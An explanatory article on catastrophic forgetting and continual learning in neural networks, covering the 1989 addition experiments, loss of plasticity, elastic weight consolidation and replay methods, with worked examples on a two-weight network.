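# Catastrophic forgetting and continual learning: a predicted limit of neural networks and what scaling did to it

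## What continual learning means

Continual learning is a machine-learning system's ability to keep improving from a stream of experience while keeping what is still useful from before. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, often lose much of their ability at one task when engineers then train them on another. Researchers described this effect in 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. Before 2020, many of them thought that scaling, meaning larger networks and datasets, would not cure it. Networks have since become much larger. Was forgetting a real limit on neural networks, and did scaling remove it, avoid it or leave it in place?

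Scaling removed the limit if engineers can now train a large network on one thing after another without it losing earlier abilities. It avoided the limit if networks can still forget but developers rarely train them in ways that cause it, for instance because they teach a model nearly everything before release and change nothing afterwards. The limit remains if some valuable kind of work needs a system that keeps learning, and no present system can do so well enough. More than one of these can be true at once, partly because people use "continual learning" for several abilities, and a system may have one and lack another.

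### Weights, training and context

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, with connections between them. The strength of each connection is called its weight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Everything the network has learned is stored in these weights, rather than in a separate list of facts that an engineer could edit line by line.

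The standard way to adjust the weights is gradient descent. A loss function L measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. The training program works out the gradient of L, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full set of weights and η is the step size. The program repeats this step many times. L covers only the examples in the current batch, so an example from last month has no influence on the step unless someone includes it in the batch again.

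Language models go through this process in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a broad mixture of writing. Fine-tuning then continues training on narrower material, such as example conversations or a company's own documents, or with a reward signal that reflects which answers people prefer. The news outlet Transformer, in *Teaching AI to learn*, notes that these later adjustments happen in big chunks before deployment. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. After release, the weights are normally frozen, and *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes language models as "deployed as mostly static artifacts".

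A frozen model can still adapt temporarily. Its context window is the text it can read at once while producing an answer, including the user's instructions and any documents supplied. If that text contains three invoices coded the way a particular firm prefers, the model will often code the fourth the same way. This is in-context learning, which *Panini* (2026) defines as adapting to examples or instructions in the input without explicit updates to the weights. The adaptation ends with the session. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a model retains nothing from one conversation in the next unless it wrote notes for itself. The software around the model, called scaffolding or, by some researchers, the harness, stores these notes and puts them back into the context window when they are relevant.

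### One rule for learning inside and outside the weights

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of professional assignments for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools), put all of these kinds of learning into one formula. After n updates a learner has weights θₙ and a persistent state sₙ, which is everything it retains outside the weights. It then receives some experience eₙ: training examples, say, or a record of its own tool calls with the feedback they drew. An update operator U turns the old pair into a new one:

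(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

For an agent with frozen weights, the right-hand side is (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so anything the agent learns has to be stored in s, as a memory, a written procedure or a revised set of instructions. Classical continual learning, the research field that developed around the problem of forgetting, changes the weights θ. It gives s at most a supporting role, such as holding a few old training examples or estimates of which weights matter most.

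Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, state the classical problem more exactly. Tasks arrive in a sequence, each with its own data distribution Dᵢ and loss Lᵢ. At step k the learner trains on the data for task k, with little or no access to the earlier data, and aims to keep this sum low:

Σᵢ≤ₖ E[Lᵢ(θ)], with each expectation taken over Dᵢ

Continual learning is difficult because the model must do well on every task so far but has data only from the latest. Hou and colleagues identify three assumptions that the field rarely stated: that learning takes place in a dedicated stage before deployment, that what is learned is stored in the weights, and that updates come from gradients computed on supplied or previously collected data. They regard these assumptions as habits from the setting in which the field developed, not as requirements of the broader goal.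 An agent that writes down a lesson after a failed task and reads it before the next one doesn't fit any of the three assumptions.

The comparison below, which follows the formula of Zhao and colleagues, shows where some common techniques fall.

| What happens | Weights θ | Outside state s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new data | change | may hold old examples |
| Test-time training, which optimises on the inputs met during use | change, in some versions | in others, an adaptive memory changes |
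| Writing a note or a reusable procedure | fixed | changes |
| In-context learning, with the context saved for later | fixed | changes |
| Reasoning longer about one question, with nothing saved | fixed | fixed |

The last row doesn't count as continual learning, however much the answer improves. Hou and colleagues use persistence as the criterion, and extra search or sampling usually leaves the system unchanged after it answers the query. *Panini* uses a broader definition that includes in-context learning. The two definitions differ less than they seem to, because the context window serves as s during a session that runs for weeks but has no effect once someone deletes the session.

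Where an agent stores a lesson also affects how well the lesson lasts. Hou and colleagues compare the weights, external memory and the context window. Writing to the weights takes the most resources but gives the most stable recall. External memory takes fewer resources to write and is easier to inspect, but the agent has to retrieve the right entry each time. The context window is the fastest to use and the most volatile.

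### Four things people mean by it

Suppose a freight company gives an AI assistant a back-office job in January. If several people there ask at the end of June whether the assistant has been "learning", they could easily mean different things.

The customs team wants the model to learn a new skill. Starting in February, it has to file declarations through an in-house program that appears nowhere in its pretraining data. It succeeds if it can use the program in March, which it could not do in January. Ideally it also gets faster at learning, so that a second odd in-house program takes less effort than the first. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* calls this forward positive transfer and gives the example of a mathematician, who learns the next concept faster after learning hundreds of others. The essay argues that current language models are weakest at this kind of cumulative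 learning, and that earlier research focused too much on interference.

The office manager worries that if the company fine-tunes the assistant on several thousand past declarations, it will no longer write a decent letter in German or reconcile the accounts as well as it did in January. Keeping old skills while learning new ones is the classical sense of continual learning, and the one in which forgetting is called catastrophic. It is also the easiest sense to achieve with frozen weights. If the company puts the customs skill in a written procedure, the assistant's weights don't change, so training can't erase its old skills.

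The assistant must also learn new facts. In April the company changes its carrier on the Rotterdam route. The assistant must stop naming the old carrier and leave its correct beliefs about the Hamburg route alone. Repeating the new name is only a small part of this. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* examines whether a system can also update stale beliefs, resolve indirect references, combine a new fact with what it already knew, and bring it up when it is only implicitly relevant. For example, if asked in May to estimate the cost of Friday's shipment, the assistant should use the new carrier's rates, even though the question mentions neither Rotterdam nor the carrier.

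The finance director cares about one recurring job, the monthly cost report. January's draft needed twenty corrections, and June's should need two. No single skill or fact would explain that improvement. Zhao and colleagues divide what an agent can carry from one task to the next into five categories: tool use and procedures, earlier files and results, strategies that worked or failed, particular users' preferences, and the conventions of the profession. The assistant will also have to deal with the effects of its own earlier actions. If it reorganised the invoice folders in March, it has to work with the new arrangement in June. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) treats this as a distinct kind of change, in which the task stays the same but the agent's earlier actions change its environment.

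It is hard to establish that a system has improved at a job, because June's report may simply have been easier, or the supplier may have switched to a better model in May. The measure we need is the gain, which is how much better a system does on a task with its earlier experience than the same system does without it. For the cost report, that means running the same model on June's figures twice, once with five months of notes and once with none. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to measure whether AI systems improve through experience in this way. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the gain should survive delay and interference, remain open to revision when the world changes, and extend beyond the particular episodes the agent remembers.

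There is some experimental evidence that a model can have one of these abilities without another. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, a fairly small one with downloadable weights. One experiment gave the model three unrelated subjects in turn: tool use, questions about company finances, and biology. One of the methods, self-distillation, trains each new version of the model partly to imitate the version before it. It did best by the office manager's standard, since it was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

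Another experiment used facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, with unchanged facts as a control. Self-distillation learned the changes poorly, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the methods that alter weights, a reinforcement-learning method, which rewarded the model for correct answers, did best on the changed facts. But it lost accuracy when the task was to predict share prices from annual reports, where the reward signal is mostly noise. The rankings could well differ for larger models or for models that reason before answering, and the paper warns against treating them as definitive. Still, a method can do very well in one sense of continual learning and poorly in another, so calling continual learning "solved" or "unsolved" means little without specifying the sense.

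### Stability and plasticity

Every version of the problem involves a tension between stability and plasticity. Stability, as *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses the term, is the ability to retain performance on earlier tasks, and plasticity is the ability to learn from new data. Carpenter and Grossberg described this tension as the stability–plasticity dilemma. If η in the gradient-descent formula is zero, the weights never move, and the network forgets nothing and learns nothing. If the network takes large steps on new data, it fits that data but may lose what it learned earlier. *FIRE* (2026) similarly states that strong stability can make a model rigid, while excessive plasticity can make it lose past knowledge.

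A network can also become rigid unintentionally. After long training on changing data, some networks get steadily worse at learning anything new, even though their weights can still change. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It is the reverse of forgetting, because earlier learning damages later learning.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) counts a drop in performance on an old problem as a failure of stability only if new learning has damaged an ability that is still useful. The freight assistant, for example, should stop recommending the old Rotterdam carrier, but it may still need the carrier's name if somebody queries an invoice from March. The paper also holds that stability and plasticity must be judged together over time, because an assistant that had learned nothing since January would still do very well on a test of old skills alone.

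*Always-On Agents* (2026) argues that freezing the weights does not remove the tension, because agents that adapt through retrieved memories and stored skills face the same trade-off outside the weights. The experiments with Qwen3-8B support this. One of the eight methods, GEPA, leaves the weights unchanged and only rewrites the model's instructions. Accuracy on the finance questions rose by almost 40% while GEPA was working on them, then fell nearly back to its starting level after GEPA rewrote the instructions for biology. A prompt has limited room, and text written for one purpose can displace text written for another.

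*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) argues that the dilemma need not apply to the network as a whole. It uses deep linear networks, a simplified kind that researchers can analyse exactly, to show that many different settings of the weights produce the same overall function. Individual connections can therefore change considerably without changing the network's behaviour, so a change in the weights is not enough to show forgetting. In practice, a setting that handles both the old task and the new one may well exist, but nothing in particular steers gradient descent towards it when training uses only the new examples.

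## What goes wrong when a network is trained on one thing after another

The gradient-descent formula is enough to show how training on a new task damages an old one. Suppose a network has learned task A, and the training program now takes one step on task B. Write ∇A and ∇B for the gradients of the two tasks' losses at the current weights. The step changes θ to θ − η∇B. Over a short distance a loss function is close to a straight slope, so the effect on the old task is roughly

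change in A's loss ≈ −η (∇A · ∇B)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the gradients point in similar directions, and a step that improves B also improves A. If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), and to this approximation the step does not affect A. If it is negative, the gradients are opposed, and the step makes A worse. The program never computes ∇A, so it cannot check which case applies.

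Just after thorough training on A, the weights sit at a minimum of A's loss, where ∇A is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no damage. The first step on B then does harm only through the curvature of A's loss, by about ½η² ∇Bᵀ H ∇B, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. This is tiny when η is small. But the step moves the weights away from the minimum, so ∇A is no longer zero. If the next steps on B keep increasing A's loss in the same direction, the two gradients are opposed and the damage grows faster.

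### A network with two weights

A network with two inputs and one output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows the whole process. Its loss is half the squared error, and both weights start at zero.

Task A is to answer 1 to the input (1, 1). The two inputs are equal, so gradient descent raises both weights at the same rate and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is correct. Task B is to answer 0 to the input (1, 0), but the network initially answers 0.5. The second input is zero, so w₂ has no effect on the answer, and training lowers only w₁ until the weights reach (0, 0.5). The network now answers 0.5 to task A instead of 1, even though the weights (0, 1) would have solved both tasks.

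With a step size of 0.1, the first step on B raises A's loss from zero to only 0.00125. After that step, the dot product of the gradients is −0.0225, and the second step more than triples A's loss, to about 0.0045. By the end of training on B, A's loss is 0.125.

If the program goes back and forth between the tasks, finishing each one before it switches, the result is quite different:

| Task just finished | w₁ | w₂ | Answer on A (should be 1) | Answer on B (should be 0) |
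|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |

Each round halves the remaining error, and the weights converge to (0, 1). Shuffled training data does the same thing but switches tasks every example or so. On average, training then follows the gradient of the sum of the two losses, which has a single minimum at (0, 1). This is why ordinary training, which shuffles its data, rarely runs into the problem, though shuffling only works while A's examples are still available.

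In this network, one step on B changes the answer to A by −η times B's current error times the dot product of the two inputs. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a dot product of 1. If B's input had been (1, −1), the dot product would have been zero, and training on B would not have changed the answer to A. O'Reilly and McClelland state two principles consistent with this expression, that overlapping representations lead to interference and that a faster learning rate causes more of it. The second principle needs qualifying because, if training on B runs to completion, a small η delays the damage but the weights still end at (0, 0.5). Slow learning protects A only if the network continues to see examples of A while it learns B.

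### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

McCloskey and Cohen, who named catastrophic interference in 1989, studied neural networks as models of human memory. In their best-known experiment, they trained a network to add. The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units (the ones between input and output) and 24 output units. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt it in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* and described how it represented numbers. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units out of twelve, so consecutive digits shared two units. The sums 1 + 7 and 2 + 7 therefore had very similar inputs, though they need different answers.

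McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 sums that include a 1, until it made no errors, and then on the 17 that include a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of this research, reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five passes through the twos. After ten passes it was 1%, and after fifteen it was zero. The network had enough capacity for both sets, since it learned addition without trouble when McCloskey and Cohen drew the problems at random from the full set. As in the two-weight example, a good solution existed, but sequential training did not find it.

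McCloskey and Cohen also compared their network with people. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, note that people could still recall more than half of it when they had stopped improving on the second. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost virtually all of the first list before it gave any correct answers from the second, even though a separate input indicated which list was in use, so the lists did not contradict each other.

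Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested whether networks could recognise items they had seen before. The networks were encoders, which learn to reproduce their input as their output, and an accurate copy counts as a sign that the item is familiar. When Ratcliff trained them on items in sequence, they rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. According to French, this happened in several types of network and with items of different sizes, and adding hidden units did not prevent it.

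Ratcliff's networks also had trouble telling studied items from new ones. With further learning they got worse at this, or improved and then got worse, whereas people generally get better. French describes an extreme case that Sharkey and Sharkey later called catastrophic remembering. A network that has learned to copy enough patterns can copy almost anything, so it responds to new items as if it had studied them. Protecting old items is therefore not enough for a good memory, because a network can answer every old question correctly and still be unable to tell old items from new ones.

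### How much of the old learning is gone?

Hetherington and Seidenberg doubted that the addition results were as serious as they looked. They reproduced the collapse using two sets of 16 sums with no overlap, the ones and the twos. Over five runs, the average number of ones sums the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five. They then retrained the network on the ones mixed with a new set, the threes. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes, and to 97.5% after five. The network relearned the ones significantly faster than it learned the threes. A control network with no earlier training on either set learned both equally easily, so the difference must have come from the earlier training.

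The weights still held some of what the network had learned about the old sums, even though it got almost none of them right. The two-weight network behaves the same way. After training on B it gets A wrong, but w₂ is still 0.5, halfway to where it needs to be. Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that much of the forgetting came from a rigid training schedule, in which the network trains on the ones, then on the twos, and never sees the ones again. Children don't learn arithmetic that way. A little retraining on the ones along the way would have prevented most of the loss. Replay, one of the main methods researchers later developed, is based on this idea.

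I think their argument shows less than it might seem to, and French reports that later work found forgetting that wasn't shallow in this way. Even where relearning is fast, someone has to keep the old examples and notice that the network needs them again. The basic effect also persisted when researchers moved from networks with 50 hidden units to deep networks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review written 35 years after the addition experiment, says that deep networks almost completely lack the ability to learn continually. A later section covers large language models, where the results are more complicated.

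### Overlap causes both forgetting and generalisation

French pictures all possible weights as a landscape. Learning the first set of patterns brings the network to one point, and learning the second brings it to another, which may be useless for the first set. French argues that the landscape has "weight cliffs", where a small move disrupts a great deal of prior learning. On a smooth landscape, a short move would do only slight damage. French cites an experiment in which Kolen and Pollack trained a tiny network on a simple logic problem from 40,000 different starting points. They found that very small changes in the starting weights could greatly change how long the network took to learn. This is only indirect evidence for cliffs, because the experiment measured how long learning took, not whether the network lost what it had already learned.

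French's other explanation, which is closer to the gradient formula, is that distributed representations overlap. Each input activates many hidden units, and each unit responds to many inputs. Two items that activate the same units depend on the same weights, so learning one changes the network's output for the other. French had tested this by adding a training step that concentrated each item's activity in fewer hidden units. With less overlap, the network forgot significantly less, provided it did not have too many patterns to learn.

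But a network also needs overlap to generalise. McClelland and colleagues showed this with a network that the psychologist David Rumelhart had designed to learn about plants and animals. It learned statements such as "a robin can fly", and came to represent similar things with similar patterns of activity. They then taught it that a sparrow is a bird, and nothing else about sparrows, while its other training continued. The network gave sparrows a pattern like those for robins and canaries, and correctly attributed to sparrows whatever the other two had in common.

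McClelland and colleagues taught the network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they trained it repeatedly on only these facts, it learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish swim and don't fly, but its answers about birds became much worse. When they mixed the penguin facts into the original training set and kept the same learning rate, the network took far longer to learn them, with little damage to its other knowledge.

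A designer who removes all overlap gets a network that forgets very little but cannot apply what it knows about robins to sparrows. The harm from overlap also depends on the material. French cites McRae and Hetherington, who found that catastrophic interference disappeared once they had pretrained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. New items in such a domain resemble what the network already knows, and learning them mostly requires changes consistent with that knowledge. Arbitrary word pairs lack this regularity, which makes them an unusually hard test.

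### Complementary learning systems

Brains also learn by adjusting connections, yet people don't forget catastrophically. McClelland and colleagues proposed that this is because the brain divides learning between two systems. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes its connections slowly, which lets it learn what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, stores individual experiences quickly. It later reinstates them in the neocortex gradually, interleaved with other experiences, much as the penguin facts were included in the mixed training set. On this account, consolidating a memory takes a long time because a faster transfer would damage existing knowledge.

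The theory draws on evidence from people and animals with hippocampal damage. After surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, a patient known as HM could barely form new memories of events and had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation. Memories from much earlier seemed intact. In some severe cases of amnesia, the affected period reaches back 15 years or more. Animal experiments make it less likely that the older memories were merely stronger. In three studies, animals with hippocampal damage performed better when more time had passed between learning and the damage. In two of these, both on rats, damage within a day of learning left performance at chance. Simple decay cannot explain why a longer interval helped, so something else about the memory must have changed during that time.

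McClelland and colleagues also mention interference in the cortex, citing a personal communication from the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich. Highly repetitive movements made the responses of neurons in the relevant area of sensory cortex much less diverse, and the affected limb lost coordination. Therapy that mixed different exercises could reverse this in both monkeys and humans.

French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time, as though the 8-second training had erased it. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. An ordinary network would behave in much the same way, but rats have a hippocampus, which should protect against this kind of forgetting. This kind of timing may not depend on the hippocampus, since McClelland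 and colleagues list several forms of conditioning that survive hippocampal damage. If so, the hippocampus protects only some kinds of learning.

The theory suggested that engineers give new information its own fast store instead of looking for a safer way to write it directly into one set of weights. French thought two permanently interacting areas were a possible solution, but stressed that it was far from obvious that they were the only one.

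### When a network stops being able to learn

The networks in the experiments above learned the new material well but lost the old. Loss of plasticity is the reverse problem, in which a network becomes less able to learn new material, whether or not it remembers its earlier tasks. The most systematic demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues at the University of Alberta, including Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning.

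Their main test used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They paired up its 1,000 classes to make a long series of tasks, in each of which the network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new images from the same two classes. They never tested it on earlier tasks, so forgetting could not directly affect the score. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

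The networks were up to 88% correct on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, at every step size, they scored close to or below a linear network, which has no hidden layers and started afresh on each task. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reported a fall in accuracy from 89% to 77%.

A second experiment added image classes five at a time until there were 100. The researchers kept all the old classes in the training data, which again ruled out forgetting as a cause, and compared the network at each stage with a fresh one trained on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after 40 classes, and by the end the older network's accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh one's.

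The most dramatic failure was in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, a widely used algorithm that developers have also applied to language models. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot adapted less and less well. It also failed when the friction stayed the same. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing in every episode. An agent's behaviour determines what data it receives, so its training data can keep changing even when its surroundings don't.

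To look for causes, Dohare and colleagues used 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels rearranged in a different way. Three changes accompanied the decline:

- Some units died. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, its gradient is zero too, and its incoming weights stop changing. At one step size, up to a quarter of the units were dead by the end.
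- The weights grew steadily larger, which can make gradient descent slower.
- The units became redundant. The measure here is the effective rank of a layer, exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ is the k-th singular value of the layer's outputs as a share of the total. It is 1 if all the units vary together, and higher when they respond in more independent ways.

These three measures correlate with the loss of plasticity but don't fully explain it. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without noticeably worsening any of them.

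The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose is continual backpropagation. It is ordinary gradient descent with one addition, which is that the program occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. It keeps a running score u for each unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. When the program replaces a low-scoring unit, it gives the new unit random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, which barely changes what the network currently does. New units start with a score of zero, so the program exempts them from replacement for a while. In the experiment with 100 classes, it replaced only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. The method eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment, and with a small penalty on large weights it kept the robot improving for the full 50 million steps.

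Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent alone is not enough for sustained learning, which also needs a continuing source of randomness, but their results are a little more mixed. On the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights with no random component kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, although it did less well on the digit and robot tasks. Continual backpropagation also doesn't cure forgetting. It scores each unit's usefulness over roughly the last hundred updates, so it could replace a unit that matters only for a task the network hasn't trained on recently.

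It is much less clear how far this applies to large models. Dohare and colleagues tried networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer on the digit tasks. The smallest lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some over 150 tasks. This suggests size helps, but a network with 10,000 units per layer trained on rearranged digits is very different from a language model. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of language models impossible at the time because a single training run would cost millions of dollars. They also note that plasticity loss may not appear at all when there are only a few tasks. It may never matter for a language model that goes through a handful of training stages and is then frozen, but it might for one that keeps learning for years after release.

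## Methods built before 2020 to reduce forgetting

The two-weight network could have solved both tasks with the weights (0, 1), but training didn't reach them because the gradient for task B contains no information about task A. Before 2020, researchers worked mainly on three remedies: penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, mixing old examples or imitations of them into the new training data, and giving each task its own part of the network.

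### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which came from the AI company DeepMind. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it from Bayes' rule by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If A and B stand for the two tasks' data, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

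The term log p(B | θ) is the ordinary loss on the new task with its sign reversed, −L_B(θ), so it needs only the new data. Everything the network has learned about A is in log p(θ | A). Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network, but it has a simple approximation, which Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, works through step by step. Training on A leaves the weights at a point θ*_A where log p(θ | A) peaks and its slope is zero. Near that point its negative is shaped like a bowl:

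−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ*_A) + constant

H, again the matrix of second derivatives, describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a network with millions of weights it would take up several terabytes, as Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one entry per weight, and trains the network on task B with this loss:

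L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

The sum works like a set of springs that pull each weight back towards its old value. Fᵢ is the stiffness of the spring on weight i, and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix:

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)²], evaluated at θ*_A

Here x comes from task A's data and y from the network's own predictions. Fᵢ measures how much those predictions change when weight i moves slightly. If they hardly change, the penalty for moving the weight is small, and training on task B can change it freely.

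### What the diagonal approximation loses

In the two-weight network, both inputs of task A are 1, so a small change to either weight has the same effect on the answer, and F is 1 for both. With λ = 1, EWC minimises

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

Task B pulls w₁ towards 0 and the penalty pulls it towards 0.5, so it settles at 0.25, while w₂ stays at 0.5. These weights give 0.75 on task A instead of 1, and 0.25 on task B instead of 0. Changing λ does not help, because it only moves w₁ to another point between 0 and 0.5 and leaves w₂ unchanged.

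Every entry of the full Fisher matrix for task A is 1. Using the full matrix makes the penalty ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is exactly A's own loss, so training reaches (0, 1) for any positive λ. The two off-diagonal entries show that w₁ can fall without harming A as long as w₂ rises by the same amount. EWC leaves these entries out and penalizes changes to each weight separately.

Ritter and his co-authors preserved interactions between weights in the same layer by approximating H separately for each layer as a product of two much smaller matrices. On a sequence of 50 tasks, a network with only 100 units in each of its two hidden layers kept an average accuracy above 90%, almost as good as training on all the data together. On five different image collections in a row, the gain over EWC was smaller, 85.4% against 83.0%. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025)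 uses a matrix that a single vector can describe, which takes less computation. The full matrix in the two-weight example happens to be of this kind.

Software often computes even the diagonal incorrectly. A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses the correct answers in the data in place of the network's predictions. In the two-weight example, the network answers A perfectly, so its error and gradient are zero, every Fᵢ is zero, and the penalty disappears. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, identifies the same flaw in general: examples that the model fits well barely affect the penalty, although later training can still make the model forget them. In practice, the shortcut may reduce accuracy only slightly. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several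 ways of computing the Fisher on a series of five photograph-sorting tasks. Accuracy was 84.9% with the exact diagonal, 83.3% with the empirical one and 69.5% with no penalty.

### Results on digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick's team first tested EWC on handwritten digits, using a different rearrangement of the pixels for each task. Plain gradient descent forgot the earlier arrangements. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task. With EWC, the network learned new tasks while retaining earlier ones, and its error rate grew only modestly as the number of tasks increased. Earlier methods had coped with two arrangements at most. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias ran a ten-task version. Average accuracy at the end was 78.5% with no protection against forgetting, 94.3%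 with EWC and 97.6% for a network trained on all the tasks' data.

The Atari experiment was much harder. An agent learned ten video games in a random order, sometimes returning to a game it had played before. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew the games from 19 that a network can learn to human level when trained on that game alone. Each game's score ran from 0 for random play to a maximum of 1 for human-level play, so the highest possible total was 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, because the agent never knew more than one game at a time. With EWC the agent learned to play several games, but did not match ten separate networks, one for each game.

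Besides EWC, this agent had a module that identified the current game, a few weights reserved for each game, and a store of recent experience for each game, which it replayed during training. EWC's penalty for a game started only after 20 million frames of play.

The team also checked the Fisher estimates by adding random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise in directions that the estimates marked as irrelevant should have had no effect, but it hurt the score as much as noise that was only scaled down on the important weights, so EWC underestimated the importance of some weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) still concluded in *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, DeepMind's public account of the work, that forgetting is "not an insurmountable challenge for neural networks".

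Penalties need no old data, but they have other drawbacks. The original EWC adds a new penalty after every task. Huszár showed that this counts early tasks twice, since the weights after task B already reflect the penalty for task A. Using a single penalty, centred on the latest weights and with the F values added up, avoids the problem and keeps storage constant. Choosing λ is harder. In Ritter's 50-task experiment, the network gradually forgot the first task with λ = 1, while with λ = 100 it remembered that task but learned new ones poorly. With the diagonal version, no value the team tried gave a good balance.

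### Replay and distillation

Replay puts the missing information back into the gradient. In its simplest form, the training program stores some examples from each task and adds a few to every later batch. Van de Ven and Tolias weighted the two parts by the number of tasks so far, N:

L = (1/N) L_new + (1 − 1/N) L_replay

On the fifth task, the old examples therefore make up four-fifths of the loss. For the two-weight network, this has the same effect as shuffling the two tasks together.

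Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in 2017, uses stored examples to compute the gradient of the loss on each old task. It then applies the dot-product test from the previous section to check whether the next step would make any of those tasks worse, and if so, it changes the direction of the step. This makes training slow. *GDumb* (2020), by Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, lists training times of 105 seconds for a plain network, 250 for EWC and 5,238 for GEM.

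Storing examples is not always possible. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, give the example of a diagnostic system that moves from one hospital to another while the first hospital's patient data must stay behind. Kirkpatrick's team objected that the amount of stored data would have to grow with the number of tasks.

One alternative to storing old examples is to generate them, an idea Robins called pseudorehearsal in 1995. In deep generative replay, a second network learns to produce images like those in the earlier tasks, and a saved copy of the main network labels them. The generator can forget too, so it trains partly on its own earlier output. The method worked well on images of digits, but van de Ven and Tolias warned that digits are easy to generate. In a test on small colour photographs that Prabhu and colleagues report, generative replay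 scored 15.3%, about the same as no protection against forgetting. Replaying stored photographs scored 41.3% and used less than a tenth of the memory.

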